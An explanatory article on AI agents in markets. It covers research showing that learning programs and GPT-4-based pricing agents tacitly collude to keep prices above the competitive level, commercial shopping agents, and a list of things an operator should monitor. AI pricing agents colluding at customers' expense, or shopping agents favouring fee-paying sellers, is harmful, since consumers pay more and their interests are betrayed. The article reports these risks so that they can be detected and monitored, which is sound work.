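| It charges $7 | $30 | $150 |

On any single day, $5 is the more profitable price whatever the rival charges, so if both cafés consider only that day, they charge $5 and earn $100 each. But if both start at $7, a café that cuts its price to $5 gains $70 that day and then loses $50 on each later day that the rival also charges $5. Two days of retaliation make the cut unprofitable, so both cafés can stay at $7 without discussing it.

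Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can learn to collude. The programs set prices in a simulated market, where they saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then gradually rose again. That response is stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone. However, the programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this behaviour, and the simulated market hardly resembled a real one.

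Language models don't need that training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. There is also evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues used changes in pricing patterns to identify German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had apparently adopted it.

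High asking prices can have causes other than collusion. The sellers in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions also asked for more when they knew exact values, but each auction took place only once, so they couldn't reward or punish anyone later. They also lost sales by asking for more, whereas collusion raises profits at customers' expense.

### Personal agents in use

OpenAI has opened its Dots, assistants that complete tasks on their own initiative, to more users (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago is selling for $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. ChatGPT's Wallet, which OpenAI is extending to more American subscribers, also requires approval for purchases (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

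Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that about 25% of people who set up Muse use it daily.

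*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Muse already shops for people and that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This could create a conflict of interest. If one shop sells a lamp for $100 and pays no fee, and another sells the same lamp for $105 and pays one, the user is better off buying from the first shop, but Meta earns more if they buy from the second.

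These figures count users, so they don't show how often agents deal with each other. Erdogan and colleagues describe a small real market where agents did so, Anthropic's Project Deal. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bargained on behalf of about 70 people and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The people then exchanged the goods.

### What simulated markets cannot show

A simulation can show that a problem is possible and help find its cause, but it cannot show how common the problem will be. In *Magentic Marketplace*, neither side learns from past sales. Real businesses would soon notice that assistants favour the first proposal and would compete to answer fastest, while developers would try to remove the bias. The simulation cannot predict the outcome because it leaves out this adaptation.

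Simulated customers also have exact, unchanging utilities, while real customers may discover what they want as they shop. Most of these experiments use copies of one model for every participant. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, exact values lowered average auction gains for all six pairs, but their effect on trade varied by pair. A mixed market can therefore behave differently from any of the single-model markets tested.

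### What an operator should monitor

The usual test of an app can miss congestion completely. Suppose Pigou's drivers split evenly between the two roads out of habit, and an app sends a random 1% of them to the short road. Those drivers average just over 30 minutes and the rest just over 45, so the app seems to save 15 minutes. If the operator then gives it to everyone, the average rises from 45 minutes to 60. The test misses this because each driver's route affects other drivers' travel times. Comparing whole towns with and without the app would have revealed the problem.

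After launch, an operator should track:

- how many people the system sends to each option, how many of them go, and how much room there is
- average results for everyone affected, including people who don't use the system, as the number of users grows
- how often a shopping agent accepts the first offer, and whether its choice changes when the same offers arrive in a different order
- whether the agent's choices favour sellers who pay a fee
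- profit margins in markets where rivals use pricing software, and how the software responds to a price cut in a simulation
- how many agents in a market run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake

The operator should also decide in advance what each warning will trigger. If the Anchor has 50 seats, for example, the system can stop recommending it once 50 people are on their way.
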